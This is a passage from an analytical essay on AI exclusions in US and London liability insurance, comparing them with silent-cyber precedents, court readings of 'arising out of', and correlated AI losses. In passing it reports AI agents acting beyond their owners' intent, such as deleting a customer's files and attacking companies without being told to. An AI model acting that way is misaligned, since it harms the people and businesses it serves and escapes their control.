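The AI process has been faster than the cyber one only through drafting and filing. ISO's 2014 exclusions also cleared nearly every jurisdiction within weeks of taking effect, but it was July 2026 before Karg wrote that recent changes had "largely completed" the removal of silent cyber from general liability policies. If AI exclusions follow that pattern, the thousands of filings since August 2025 are an early step.

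No one requires US insurers to choose between excluding AI risk and covering it explicitly. Insurers using ISO's programme had to attach either the cyber exclusion or a form that sold some of the cover back, but they can decline every ISO form on AI, leave their policies silent on it and remain within the programme.

Market conditions give insurers a reason to put off that decision. Insurance Insider's sources said in June 2026 that they did not often see US insurers using the AI exclusions. Several pointed to falling prices for liability insurance, which make insurers reluctant to offer customers less cover. UK insurers gave the PRA a similar excuse about cyber in 2018, but the PRA and Lloyd's overruled them. In London, the Lloyd's Market Association had not written equivalent AI exclusions by June 2026. David Powell, its head of technical underwriting, said it was "waiting for an instruction"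 from the market, though he saw growing interest in wording that covers AI.

Australia's financial regulator, APRA, came closer to intervening on 30 April 2026, when it wrote to all the banks, insurers and pension trustees it supervises about AI. Regulation Tomorrow presents the letter as a reminder to insurers to deal with AI exposure in the policies they sell as well as in their own operations. Most of APRA's requests concerned governance, such as having boards understand AI well enough to challenge management. APRA also found that companies were weak at monitoring AI systems once in use. It threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against those that failed to manage the risk.

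As Regulation Tomorrow describes it, the letter contained no instruction for insurers to exclude or affirm AI cover in each policy. It was less specific about silent cover than the PRA had been in 2017 and much less demanding than the 2019 Lloyd's rule. An Australian insurer could satisfy much of it by improving oversight of the AI it uses to handle claims, and still leave every customer's policy silent about AI.

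### Whether exclusions or compulsory clarity did the work

At Lloyd's, a requirement that insurers either affirm or exclude cyber cover ended silent cover. Exclusions removed much of the cover, but the requirement could have worked even if every insurer had chosen to affirm cyber cover. Exclusions alone would have worked more slowly. London property insurers had virus exclusions from 2001 and US liability insurers had data-breach exclusions from 2014, yet regulators were still asking both markets to deal with silent cyber years later.

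The clauses available to insurers depended heavily on the type of insurance. Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026) lists the association's wording for each type as of 19 March 2026. For ordinary commercial property, the clauses are LMA5400, LMA5401 and a few variations, all of which exclude cyber losses either entirely or with a limited write-back. Most general liability business has the same two options. Employers' liability has only clauses that affirm cover, and the main clauses for company directors affirm it either fully or with a limited exclusion. A general-purpose affirming clause, LMA5523, is also available.

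The list suggests that when insurers had to decide, they expected to exclude cyber from property and general liability policies and keep it in several others, though it doesn't show how many policies use each clause. That should worry brokers such as Marsh that want clearer AI cover in standard policies. A rule requiring US insurers to state their position on AI would reduce disputes, but some insurers whose policies are now silent, and who may well have to pay AI claims, would probably exclude AI.

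The PRA accepted explicit cover, limits and even free cover as remedies for an unpriced risk, as long as the insurer had worked out what it might cost. As a precedent for AI, the London response supports making a decision about each policy, but it doesn't show that carriers have to exclude the risk.

### The silent cyber cover that remains

Some silent cyber cover has survived. Karg says a majority of carriers have adopted CG 40 35 or similar wording, but gives no figure. Insurers that do not follow ISO's programme can still sell liability policies without a cyber exclusion, and older policies without one can still produce claims. In October 2021, well after the first Lloyd's deadline, CyberCube, AM Best and Aon projected $12.5 billion of silent cyber losses in property insurance. The projection concerned US insurers, which the Lloyd's rule mostly did not reach.

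In March 2021 Lloyd's relaxed its requirement for explicit cyber wording in policies that cover only earthquake, flood or windstorm, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Provision of coverage clarity in respect of cyber exposures* (2021). Such wording would add little because these policies pay for damage from the named event, whatever part a computer played in it. For example, if a flood damages a warehouse after hackers disable its pumps, the insurer pays for the flood damage.

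*Provision of coverage clarity in respect of cyber exposures* (Davison, 2021) extended the same reasoning to directors' and officers' insurance that September. These policies pay when someone accuses a company's leaders of a wrongful act, and Lloyd's accepted that they do so "howsoever caused". Insurers could therefore comply without mentioning cyber in the policy wording, but had to use a suitable exclusion if they wanted to exclude or limit cyber cover.

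The same reasoning supports Marsh's view that many AI losses are old losses with a new cause. If shareholders sue directors for a reckless acquisition, the accusation is much the same whether the directors relied on a chatbot or a consultant. W.R. Berkley's broad AI exclusion is for policies that cover such suits, which Lloyd's decided were clear enough without mentioning cyber. The argument is weaker for general liability. Coverage A also depends on the harm and not on the tool that caused it, but Lloyd's gave that class no such blanket exception.

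## Whether AI can be cut out of a policy as cyber was

Cyber exclusions are usually defined by the type of event or by what was damaged. ISO's early changes covered electronic data, and its 2023 form, CG 40 35, covers cyber incidents. Most claims against a shop or a builder involve neither. The AI exclusions are defined by a technology, which may have helped write the shop's labels, safety notices and emails to customers. How much cover they remove depends on how closely the AI must be connected to the loss, and the only wording on this in the ISO forms is "arising out of".

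### What the ISO forms exclude

Each of the three short ISO forms that PropertyCasualty360 reprinted adds an exclusion for harm "arising out of" generative AI and a definition of generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), CG 40 48 as an insurer would attach it, fits on one page.

| Form | Policy it amends | Bodily injury and property damage | Personal and advertising injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Excluded | Excluded |
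| CG 40 48 | CGL | Still covered | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations policy | Excluded | Not part of this cover |

A CGL policy normally covers injuries from the business's products under Coverage A. CG 40 47 alone can therefore remove a manufacturer's product cover, even if CG 35 08 is never attached.

All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". Text, images, audio, video and code are listed only as examples. According to Big "I", Verisk based the definition on sources from government and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association. But the NAIC's 2023 definition covers systems that generate content and doesn't include "responses".

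That extra word broadens the definition because almost any trained system responds to something. The word "ability" broadens it further, because a system can qualify by what it is able to do, even if it did something else when the loss occurred. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word seems to meet the definition, since it has learned from data and creates text. If it changed "15 ml" to "50 ml" on a weedkiller label, an insurer could at least argue that the resulting injury arose out of generative AI.

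The forms also don't specify whose AI must be involved. Suppose a customer asks a public chatbot how to thin a shop's varnish, follows bad advice, and sues the shop over the fumes. Even if the shop has never used AI, CG 40 47 could exclude the claim, because nothing in the form limits the exclusion to the policyholder's own systems. The wording that Haynes Boone criticises for its breadth is narrower here, because it applies only to use "by the insured". Presenters from Insuraviews, whose findings Big "I" summarised, also found that the definitions they reviewed did not separate a company's internal AI tools from services it buys. They predicted a "broad sweep" when claims arrive.

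The CG 40 47 exclusion doesn't contain the word "use", but Gallagher describes it as removing cover for certain losses from "the use of" generative AI, which is the natural way to read it.

### What Berkley's exclusion adds

W.R. Berkley's form for directors' and professional policies, which it calls absolute, removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" a long list of things. Taken together, the accounts by Big "I", Carrier Management and the lawyers' blog Policyholder Pulse show that the list includes:

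- any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by any person or entity, including to create or send content
- a failure to identify content that somebody else produced with AI
- the company's policies and procedures on AI
- breaches of legal duties over the use of AI, or of laws that regulate AI or disclosures about it
- statements, disclosures or representations about AI
- demands or regulatory requirements to investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks

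Several of the excluded claims don't involve an AI system causing harm. If a company falsely tells investors that AI has cut its costs by 30%, shareholders may sue the directors when the share price falls. The company might not own any AI. An accountant who accepts a forged invoice could lose cover because the forger used an image generator, even if the accountant works entirely on paper.

Berkley's definition of AI is also wider. According to Jones Day, it includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which can be predictions, recommendations or decisions as well as content. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) calls the definition "extraordinarily broad", which seems right, since it covers both spam filters and credit-scoring models.

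The first half follows, almost word for word, the OECD's definition of AI, which many governments use in regulation. A legislator can start with a broad definition and then set different rules for different uses, but an insurer that puts the same definition in an exclusion removes cover for every use.

Other insurers have borrowed the OECD's definition less carefully. The Insurer (2025), a trade news service, found that Cincinnati Financial had added words about "derived synthetic content" to the OECD text, apparently narrowing a definition of all AI to generative AI. Frederick Mutual's definition was circular, describing AI as anything that uses AI. Insurers can fix these drafting mistakes, and state regulators have rejected some forms over poor definitions.

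Berkley's exclusion looks deliberately broad. Alexandra Bretschneider, who leads the cyber practice at the insurance broker Johnson Kendall Johnson, said the company excludes "any dependence upon any utilization of AI", according to Davis's *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*. She had also seen such language in employment and crime policies.

### Exclusions for AI agents

For most AI agents, the agentic AI exclusions that Verisk was working on in July 2026 would overlap with ISO's existing forms. An agent that books deliveries or changes prices usually runs on a language model, which can create text and code, so the agent already falls within ISO's definition of generative AI.

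A separate exclusion could still help insurers in two ways. It could prevent a policyholder from arguing that an injury arose out of an agent's action, such as unlocking a gate, rather than content the agent created. It could also give insurers a narrower option than CG 40 47. A cautious underwriter might keep covering a builder that uses a chatbot to draft letters but refuse to cover one that lets an agent order materials and direct machinery.

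The Insuraviews presenters found that some insurers have already filed definitions of AI that name autonomous agents alongside language models and image generators. One presenter thought the wording developing in these filings could lead to "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". Big "I" expects litigation over the definitions, since a chatbot that gives information is different from an agent with broad access to a company's systems.

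Cyber insurers have a similar problem. In *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Rooprai and Saini (2026) describe how AI agents have complicated years of work on defining a hack. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's files using a password its owner gave it may not have gained unauthorized access.

### Excluding a tool instead of an event

In *AI Exclusions*, Harrington (2026) tests Berkley's exclusion by replacing AI with "a computer or computers". Nobody would accept the reworded exclusion, because nearly all business now involves a computer, so the policy would be useless. The substitution is a fair test of where AI exclusions could lead if AI becomes as common as computers.

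CL380, a London insurance clause from 2003, excluded computer losses only if the computer was used "as a means for inflicting harm". It didn't apply if a clerk typed the wrong quantity into a stock system by mistake. The ISO and Berkley AI forms contain no comparable limit.

Naming a tool is not enough to make an AI exclusion unworkable. Coverage A of the CGL policy already excludes injuries arising out of the use of cars, aircraft or boats that the policyholder owns or operates, and businesses have lived with that for decades. The exclusion works because everyone can recognise a car, and a business knows whether it operates one and can buy motor insurance for the risk.

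AI is harder to recognise. Erin Kenneally, who runs the company DLTASKOP, said people underestimate how hard it is to tell whether, and to what extent, AI caused a loss "because it's so embedded" (Cyber Insurance News' *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026)). A bakery knows that it owns a van, but it may not know that its accounting software started using a language model after last month's update.

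*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* accepts silent cyber as the model for silent AI but argues that AI raises a harder question. With silent cyber, the question was usually whether a cyber event had caused an ordinary loss. With AI, a court may have to decide whether the system caused the loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or was just part of the background. A car can also play any of these roles, but its role in a particular loss is usually obvious.

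Insurers might avoid this by naming an AI event, as they named cyber events. But many AI errors occur while the system is working as its owner intended, with no intruder and no breakdown. Kenneally coded 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber control would have applied in 329 of them, or 92%. One of her examples is a fabricated legal citation, which requires no security breach. This is one person's coding of public reports, not a measure of insurance claims, but it suggests that the event-based language of the cyber forms would miss most of what AI insurers worry about.

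### How courts read "arising out of"

The 2014 data-breach forms also use "arising out of", so the phrase doesn't distinguish the AI exclusions from the cyber ones. It matters more in the AI forms because many more losses may arise out of AI than out of a data breach.

State courts disagree about what "arising out of" means. In *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court said it requires only that the injury would not have happened without the thing named, even if that thing was not the direct cause. In *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual* (1993), South Carolina's Supreme Court read the phrase more narrowly in an exclusion, to mean "caused by", which helps the policyholder.

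Rosanes reports an example, from a paper by the law firm Reed Smith and the software company Haven Safety AI, that shows why this difference matters. A company uses AI to investigate workplace accidents, and its output contributes to a worker's injury. Suppose the AI blames a forklift accident on the driver when the real cause was a faulty brake. The company retrains the driver and leaves the brake alone, and the forklift hits a visiting contractor. In Texas, the insurer could argue that a correct report would have prevented the second accident. In South Carolina, the contractor's injury looks more like the result of a bad brake. (The example has to involve an outsider, since a CGL policy generally excludes injuries to the company's own employees.)

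An exclusion may also fail when a loss has two causes. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol so that it fired too easily, then drove off-road while hunting. The truck hit a bump, and the pistol went off and injured a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a motor vehicle. The California Supreme Court still made the home insurer pay, because filing the trigger was careless in itself and had nothing to do with driving.

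On that reasoning, the shelving company whose chatbot overstated the load limit might keep its cover if weak brackets alone would have made it liable. Insurers often try to prevent this by excluding a loss whatever else contributed to it. ISO's AI forms lack that wording, so policyholders have more room to argue for cover than the broad definition suggests.

Courts also resolve ambiguity against the insurer, so a judge who found two reasonable meanings of "responses" in ISO's definition could choose the narrower. Berkley's "any actual or alleged use" is harder to attack this way because it is broad but fairly clear. A policyholder might do better to argue that the exclusion leaves the policy with almost no value, which courts in many states try to avoid. That argument would be weak for a restaurant with CG 40 47, because its policy would still cover most accidents on the premises. It would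 be much stronger for a consultancy that produces all its reports in AI-assisted software and has Berkley's exclusion on its professional policy.

### Four claims under three exclusions

Four invented claims show how differently the wordings work. Each assumes that the policy would have paid without the exclusion. The data-breach form is CG 21 06 from 2014. Berkley's form is not for CGL policies, and directors' and professional policies generally don't cover injuries, so the last column tests Berkley's wording, not a policy that anyone is likely to hold.

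| Claim | CG 21 06 | CG 40 47 | Berkley's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal a gym's customer records | Excluded | Covered, unless generative AI played a part | Covered, unless anyone's AI played a part |
| A chatbot writes an advertisement that defames a rival | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| A ladder designed partly with a generative model collapses | Covered | Disputed | Excluded |
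| A non-generative vision system passes a cracked bottle, which cuts a customer | Covered | Probably covered | Excluded |

If hackers stole a gym's records, the cyber exclusion CG 21 06 would apply because they gained access to confidential information, however they did it, whereas the AI exclusions depend on the method. If the hackers tricked an employee with an email written by a chatbot, the gym's insurer could argue that the theft arose out of generative AI. Berkley's wording makes that argument easier because it applies to AI use by any person, which would include a criminal. Bretschneider saw no value in an exclusion that would leave a company covered when a human fools it but not when a deepfake does. The gym would also struggle to prove how the hackers wrote their email, although in most states the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies.

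A false advertisement written by a chatbot is the easiest case for the AI exclusions. Suppose a mattress shop asks a chatbot for an advertisement, and the chatbot invents a safety recall of a competitor's mattresses. The chatbot wrote the words that caused the harm, so CG 40 48 would also exclude the claim. The result would be less clear if the shop's owner had made up the recall and asked the chatbot only to correct the spelling. The false statement would then have come from a person, and a court might well decide that the AI's role was incidental.

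Suppose an engineer asks a generative model for ten ladder hinge designs, picks one and chooses the steel for it. The hinge breaks and a customer falls. If the shape was the problem, the injury arose out of generative AI under almost any reading. If the steel was too thin for any hinge, it probably did not. The case is harder if the shape would have been safe in thicker steel, because neither the model's choice nor the engineer's was dangerous alone. Texas's test would favour the insurer, and South Carolina's might favour the manufacturer. Both sides would need experts, and they might have to reconstruct what the model had proposed years earlier. Berkley's wording avoids this dispute, since the company used AI and the claim is at least attributable to that use, but it removes the cover even if the engineer made most of the decisions.

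A camera system at a bottling plant sorts bottles into sound and cracked. It decides but does not create, which is how Big "I" distinguishes ordinary AI from generative AI in its account of the ISO forms. An insurer could argue that "pass" is a response, and so the system meets the definition of generative AI. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because the definition would then cover nearly every trained system. The answer could change if the plant switched to a general-purpose model that can also write essays, since the definition depends on what the system can do. Lyons uses a faulty vision system on a production line to explain why insurers worry about AI, but the first form the article discusses, ISO's, would probably leave that system covered.

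Whether CG 21 06 applies is clear in all four cases, and the answer would be the same if nobody knew whether AI was involved. Whether CG 40 47 applies is clear in only one. Berkley's wording is more predictable than CG 40 47, but only because it excludes so much.

### When a lawsuit merely alleges that AI was involved

An insurer usually has to decide whether to defend a lawsuit before anyone has established the facts. In most states its duty to defend depends on the allegations in the complaint, as it did for Landry's, and one allegation that might be covered is generally enough to require a defense.

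ISO's AI forms do not include the word "alleged", unlike others in the same batch. The assault form excludes injuries from "actual, alleged or threatened" assault, and the human trafficking form also applies to alleged trafficking. A policyholder could therefore argue that ISO left the word out of the AI forms on purpose, and that the exclusions apply only if AI actually played a part.

Suppose the injured customer's lawyer claims that a chatbot wrote the shelving company's leaflet, when in fact an employee wrote it. Under Berkley's wording, the false allegation would be enough to remove cover. Under CG 40 47, the insurer might still refuse to defend, because courts usually accept the complaint's allegations as they stand when deciding whether an insurer must defend. The company would have a good reply if the complaint also alleged ordinary carelessness, since the customer could then win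 without proving anything about a chatbot.

Injured people have a reason not to mention AI in their complaints. A customer with a $300,000 claim against a small company wants an insurer to pay it, so a careful lawyer may allege that a load limit was wrong without saying who or what produced it. The insurer would then have to look for AI in the company's records, and states differ on whether it may use evidence from outside the complaint to refuse to defend the company. The exclusion may therefore remove less cover than its wording suggests, at least until the facts come out and the insurer decides whether to pay damages.

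### No leading court decision yet

Covington (2023) warned in May of that year, before any of these forms existed, that poorly drafted AI exclusions could cause costly disputes over ordinary injuries with an "arguable nexus" to an algorithm. The courts have yet to settle the point. Alana McMullin told Claims Journal (republished by Carrier Management) that there had been no bellwether case to show how later ones are likely to go. Lyons's article, in a magazine issue dated December 2026, still describes the coverage disputes as yet to come.

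McMullin expects the first court cases over AI exclusions to involve directors' and professional policies. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and what companies told shareholders, and many such claims are made under those policies. The first important ruling may therefore interpret wording like Berkley's and give CGL policyholders little guidance on ISO's.

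A court decision on CG 40 47 could take years. Before a coverage case can begin, someone has to be hurt while a policy with the form is in force and sue the policyholder, and the insurer has to refuse the claim. The Landry's data-breach dispute took about five and a half years from the end of the breach to the appeals court's ruling. At that pace, an injury in autumn 2026 would lead to an appellate ruling around mid-2032, when businesses may be using AI in ways the form's drafters did not have in mind.

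### Narrower forms and write-backs

A reasonable reply to much of this is that the ISO forms are optional and exclude only generative AI, and that an insurer that finds CG 40 47 too broad can use CG 40 48. Joe Lam of Verisk said insurers wanted "additional underwriting flexibility", not a single rule for every customer.

CG 40 48 is much better drafted for this purpose than the other endorsement, even though the wording is the same. Coverage B is mostly about harmful words and images, and one can often tell whether AI produced them. Of the four claims above, CG 40 48 would clearly exclude only the advertisement. The difficult arguments about causation mostly concern Coverage A, where the AI is several steps removed from a broken hinge or a cut hand.

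PropertyCasualty360 says the forms are meant to clarify that ISO's general liability policy was never written with generative AI in mind. But it adds that attaching one will generally reduce coverage, because the policy did not previously exclude AI. Those statements are hard to reconcile, and a business with a claim under its 2025 policy could use the second to argue that it was covered until the insurer added the exclusion.

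ISO lets an insurer choose which parts of the policy exclude AI. Its forms do not let the insurer exclude injuries that AI directly causes while covering those in which AI was a minor tool. The 2014 cyber forms were more flexible in this respect, since CG 21 06 has a write-back for some bodily injuries. None of the three AI forms has a write-back, so an insurer that wants one has to draft and file it.

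The Insuraviews presenters predict that AI exclusions will split, as cyber exclusions did, into blanket versions and versions that restore cover for AI use that is auditable and that the customer has disclosed. The second kind would suit a hospital group with a register of its AI systems. A roofing contractor could declare the chatbot that drafts its safety instructions, but it couldn't declare one inside its scheduling software if it didn't know about it.

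## Whether AI losses will be large and strike many policies at once

An insurer can handle many claims, even costly ones, if they are mostly unrelated. Suppose a hypothetical insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in any year, and one customer's claim doesn't make another's more likely. On average, the insurer will receive 100 claims a year and pay $10 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims, worth $1 million. In about 19 years out of 20, the insurer will pay between $8 million and $12 million.

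Now suppose that 20% of those customers have a claim in the same year because they all relied on one faulty AI model. The insurer owes $200 million, which is 20 years of ordinary claims.

Selling more policies makes the total cost of unrelated claims easier to predict. With 100 policies, the standard deviation is about as large as the expected cost. It falls to a tenth of the expected cost with 10,000 policies and a hundredth with a million. But selling more policies does not reduce the share of customers affected by a common fault. If a fault affected 20% of customers, an insurer with a million policies would owe $20 billion.

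Even a rare shared fault is expensive to insure. If this one had a 1% chance of happening each year, it would add $2 million to the average annual cost, or $200 per policy. The insurer would also need roughly $200 million available in case it happened. If investors wanted an 8% return on that money, the insurer would have to pay another $16 million a year, or $1,600 per policy, which is more than the $1,000 that ordinary claims cost.

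CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich, who works on intangible risks at the insurance broker Aon, as saying that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* reports that he thinks they could absorb a very large AI loss at a single company. Policy limits help explain the difference. If one customer with a $1 million limit loses a $1 billion lawsuit, its insurer pays $1 million plus the cost of the defence. If 10,000 customers each lose a $100,000 lawsuit, every claim is within its limit, and insurers owe the full $1 billion.

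### How AI claims could build up

RAND's report describes several ways in which AI losses could accumulate across policies. Hinton lists these among them:

- Universal attacks exploit the same weakness in many AI systems at once.
- Common model dependency means that many businesses rely on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI system that other products run on, or on the same cloud company.
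- AI can act as a force multiplier for existing kinds of cyberattack, for example by writing better phishing emails or finding software flaws faster.
- A legal shock is a court ruling or enforcement action that suddenly exposes many companies to claims over a common AI practice.

Cheaper and faster hacking mainly threatens cyber insurers. The think tank CSIS quotes William Altman of the risk modelling company CyberCube, who says the cost of paying a ransomware team used to limit which targets were worth attacking. If AI does the team's work, small businesses that were not worth attacking become targets. CSIS also cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from over two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. But a CGL insurer that uses ISO's 2023 cyber exclusion, CG 40 35, has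 already excluded injury and damage from such attacks, so an AI exclusion would add little.

A legal shock could reach CGL policies more easily. For example, 5,000 small businesses might have used the same image generator for their advertisements since 2024. If a court ruled in 2028 that the generator's pictures copied a photo library's work, the businesses could claim under Coverage B of policies they had bought years earlier.

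Insurers might recover little from the AI companies after this particular shock. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover their customers' costs from intellectual property claims, but not from bodily injury or defamation claims. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. A shop that pays $30 a month for a chatbot could therefore recover at most $360 from OpenAI towards a $100,000 injury claim. An insurer that had paid the claim for the shop could usually recover no more than that, though the injured person might sue OpenAI directly.

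### How many customers one faulty model would reach

Dependence on a few models is the strongest reason to expect AI claims to arrive together. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July by the AI insurance company AIUC. Employees also make mistakes and fall for tricks, they write, but nobody updates every employee's mind at the same moment. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes concentration among foundation models as the clearest new problem for insurers, and invented output and declining accuracy as more familiar risks.

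However, businesses that use the same model may not suffer the same losses. A garden centre and an accountant may use the same chatbot for different questions, and an error in its advice on pesticides will not affect the accountant. Some businesses will also catch the error before it hurts anyone.

In the example above, one fault led to claims on 20% of the policies, which is a very high share. Suppose instead that 40% of the 10,000 customers use the faulty model, 5% of those use it for the task it gets wrong, and a tenth of those act on the answer without noticing the mistake. If someone is hurt each time, the insurer receives 20 claims and owes $2 million, only a fifth of its usual annual cost. If nobody checked the answers, it would receive 200 claims and owe $20 million.

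These percentages are invented too. They show how much depends on what businesses do with AI and how closely they check it, and insurers have collected little information about either. Checking may also weaken, because a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before using it, whereas a business may deploy an AI agent so that nobody has to approve each step.

### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

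CSIS argues that AI losses could spread in a way that cyber losses do not. It describes cyber losses as "bounded by the IT architecture of individual organizations", because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to every other company with the same software. That is true of an ordinary breach such as the one at Landry's, where the thieves who copied card details did not gain access to every other restaurant group that used the same payment devices.

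NotPetya is a clear counterexample, because it spread around the world from one accounting program's updates. Merck's own systems determined how much damage Merck suffered, but the same attack also hit other companies.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 involved no attacker. CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software runs on many large organisations' computers, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Trout and colleagues put the economic losses in the US alone at "some tens of billions" of dollars, which would exceed the usual $10 billion estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage. Insurers would have paid only part of those losses.

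In an earlier section, the CSIS paper cites the CrowdStrike outage as an example, from conventional software, of the correlated losses it expects from AI. That contradicts its claim that cyber losses stay within each company's systems. Its narrower point about concentration is sound, because a handful of models may end up in more businesses, doing more kinds of work, than any one security program.

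Correcting the claim makes the cyber precedent more relevant to AI, because insurers have already seen one supplier's software cause losses at companies around the world. But two companies accounted for more than 80% of NotPetya's insured cost of about $3 billion. Although the attack spread widely, it did not produce the thousands of similar claims that Kalinich fears.

An AI fault could also be harder to notice. Blank airport screens are obvious, but a wrong load limit looks just like a correct one and could stay in use for months. Once a provider discovers the fault, it can correct its model for every customer at once, although this would not fix leaflets that businesses had already printed. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed had to be repaired individually.

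The comparison is weakest for the policies that ISO's AI exclusions amend. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage mainly cost businesses their own income, data and repair bills, which are the kinds of losses that property and cyber policies insure. If a chatbot provider went offline for a week, a shop might lose sales, but its CGL insurer would probably have nothing to pay because the shop had not injured anyone. Thousands of CGL claims would require a model that kept working and led many separate businesses to hurt people, damage property, or publish something defamatory, and neither cyber event is an example of that.

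### Lawsuits and incidents so far

The steepest increase that supports the carriers' case comes from Testudo, the AI insurance company. CSIS reports that Testudo found a 978% rise in the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The total had passed 700 by then, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. These figures imply a total of only about 65 lawsuits in 2021, so a large percentage increase was almost inevitable once ChatGPT appeared.

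A cumulative total also can't fall, even when people file fewer lawsuits. Testudo's other figure, a 137% rise in filings from 2024 to 2025, is better evidence that the problem is growing. Testudo compiles the database and sells insurance against AI lawsuits, so it benefits if businesses find these numbers alarming.

Other counts differ widely. CSIS also cites an estimate by Wolfe Research, an investment research company. Trout and colleagues counted cases in a George Washington University database. RAND appears to have used the same database but found more cases.

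| Who counted | What they counted | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues | Generative AI and similar systems, filed from 2023 to 2025 | 173 |
| RAND | Generative AI | 249 |
| Testudo | Generative AI in the US, 2020 to 2025 | More than 700 |
| Wolfe Research | Consumer lawsuits related to AI against US businesses, 2025 only | About 800 |

Wolfe Research found more lawsuits in one year than Testudo found in six, presumably because it counted more kinds of AI. The counts depend too heavily on the definition to be a sound basis for a premium. They do show that lawsuits are increasing, though even the highest count is tiny compared with the millions of civil cases US courts receive each year.

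RAND's breakdown is more useful to a general liability insurer than the totals. Of the 249 lawsuits it covers, 150 (60%) allege that AI developers violated intellectual property rights or trained their models improperly, according to Hinton. These suits concern how companies such as Anthropic developed their models, not what happened when a shop or a builder used one.

RAND found a different pattern in a public database of AI incidents, where 599 of 713 generative AI incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. It cautioned that the incidents had not all been fully confirmed. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses that deploy AI "barely register in the data yet".

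### How much would reach a CGL policy

Commercial general liability policies would cover very little of this litigation. They normally insure copyright infringement only in advertising, which leaves out nearly all of the 150 lawsuits about building AI models. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that 11.9% of the lawsuits in Testudo's database concern patents, which general liability policies almost always exclude.

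Most deepfakes wouldn't lead to a CGL claim either. A criminal who fakes an executive's voice to steal money harms the company that pays, which would claim for its own loss under crime or cyber insurance. If somebody posts a fake video of a politician, there may be no insured business to sue.

Misinformation is closer to what CGL policies cover, because a chatbot's false statement can lead to a defamation claim under Coverage B. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re agrees that CGL policies may cover defamation and advertising injury. It adds that product liability insurance may cover physical harm that AI causes, but not discrimination or financial loss.

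That leaves 99 lawsuits and 114 incidents outside RAND's two largest categories. Some might involve injury or damage that a CGL policy would cover, but others concern privacy, civil rights, fraud or poor management. The published totals do not separate out claims by people physically injured by an ordinary business's AI, which are the claims that matter most here.

The largest individual claims are becoming more serious. Trout and colleagues contrast the refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot with recent wrongful death lawsuits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Coverage A could apply to a death. But they expect such large settlements partly because the defendants are wealthy. A small company with a $1 million CGL limit would not bring its insurer a claim of that size.

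Trout and colleagues also found that AI may be getting safer per use while causing more harm overall. They combined several measures into an index of incidents and another of usage. By 2025 incidents had risen to almost four times their 2023 level and usage to 19 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. An insurer that bases a shop's premium on its sales would still face more risk, because the shop is using far more AI. Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums partly on how much AI a customer uses.

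Their result is only a rough guide because the incident index mixes lawsuits and reported harms with accounts that AI companies banned, and covers just three years. They also acknowledge that businesses have reason to hide AI failures. Using a simpler count, the broker WTW found that incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026).

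AI agents could change the pattern, although those that attacked companies in 2026 without being directly told to caused no reported damage, according to Rooprai and Saini.

### The estimate that over 90% of the exposure is silent

Trout and colleagues date AIUC's 90% figure for silent exposure to AI agents to March 2026. News reports described it as a finding of AIUC's research, but the passage that gives it includes no calculation and cites an Aon fact sheet. According to the bibliography, the researchers consulted the fact sheet on 31 December 2025, so the March date is odd.

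AIUC also has a commercial interest in safety standards and audits, which it planned to offer alongside insurance (Fortune, 2025). Some people in the industry dismiss its warnings as overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that fear of legal liability had held back larger companies' use of AI. That may be true, and it is a reason to want AI insurance, but it does not support the 90% figure.

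The report's long list of co-authors adds less support than it seems to, because the report states that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim in it. The co-authors include Kalinich, two other Aon employees, and Sasha Romanosky, who also co-wrote RAND's report. RAND's finding that most carriers are silent on AI is therefore not entirely independent support for AIUC's estimate, although it rests on insurers' filings, which anyone can check.

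The estimate is probably about right, because in early 2026 few insurers sold policies that expressly covered AI agents and most ordinary policies did not mention AI. Nearly all of any exposure therefore had to be silent. But the percentage does not show how large the exposure was. A total of $50 million would be a minor problem for the industry, while $50 billion could bankrupt some insurers, even if 90% were silent in both cases.

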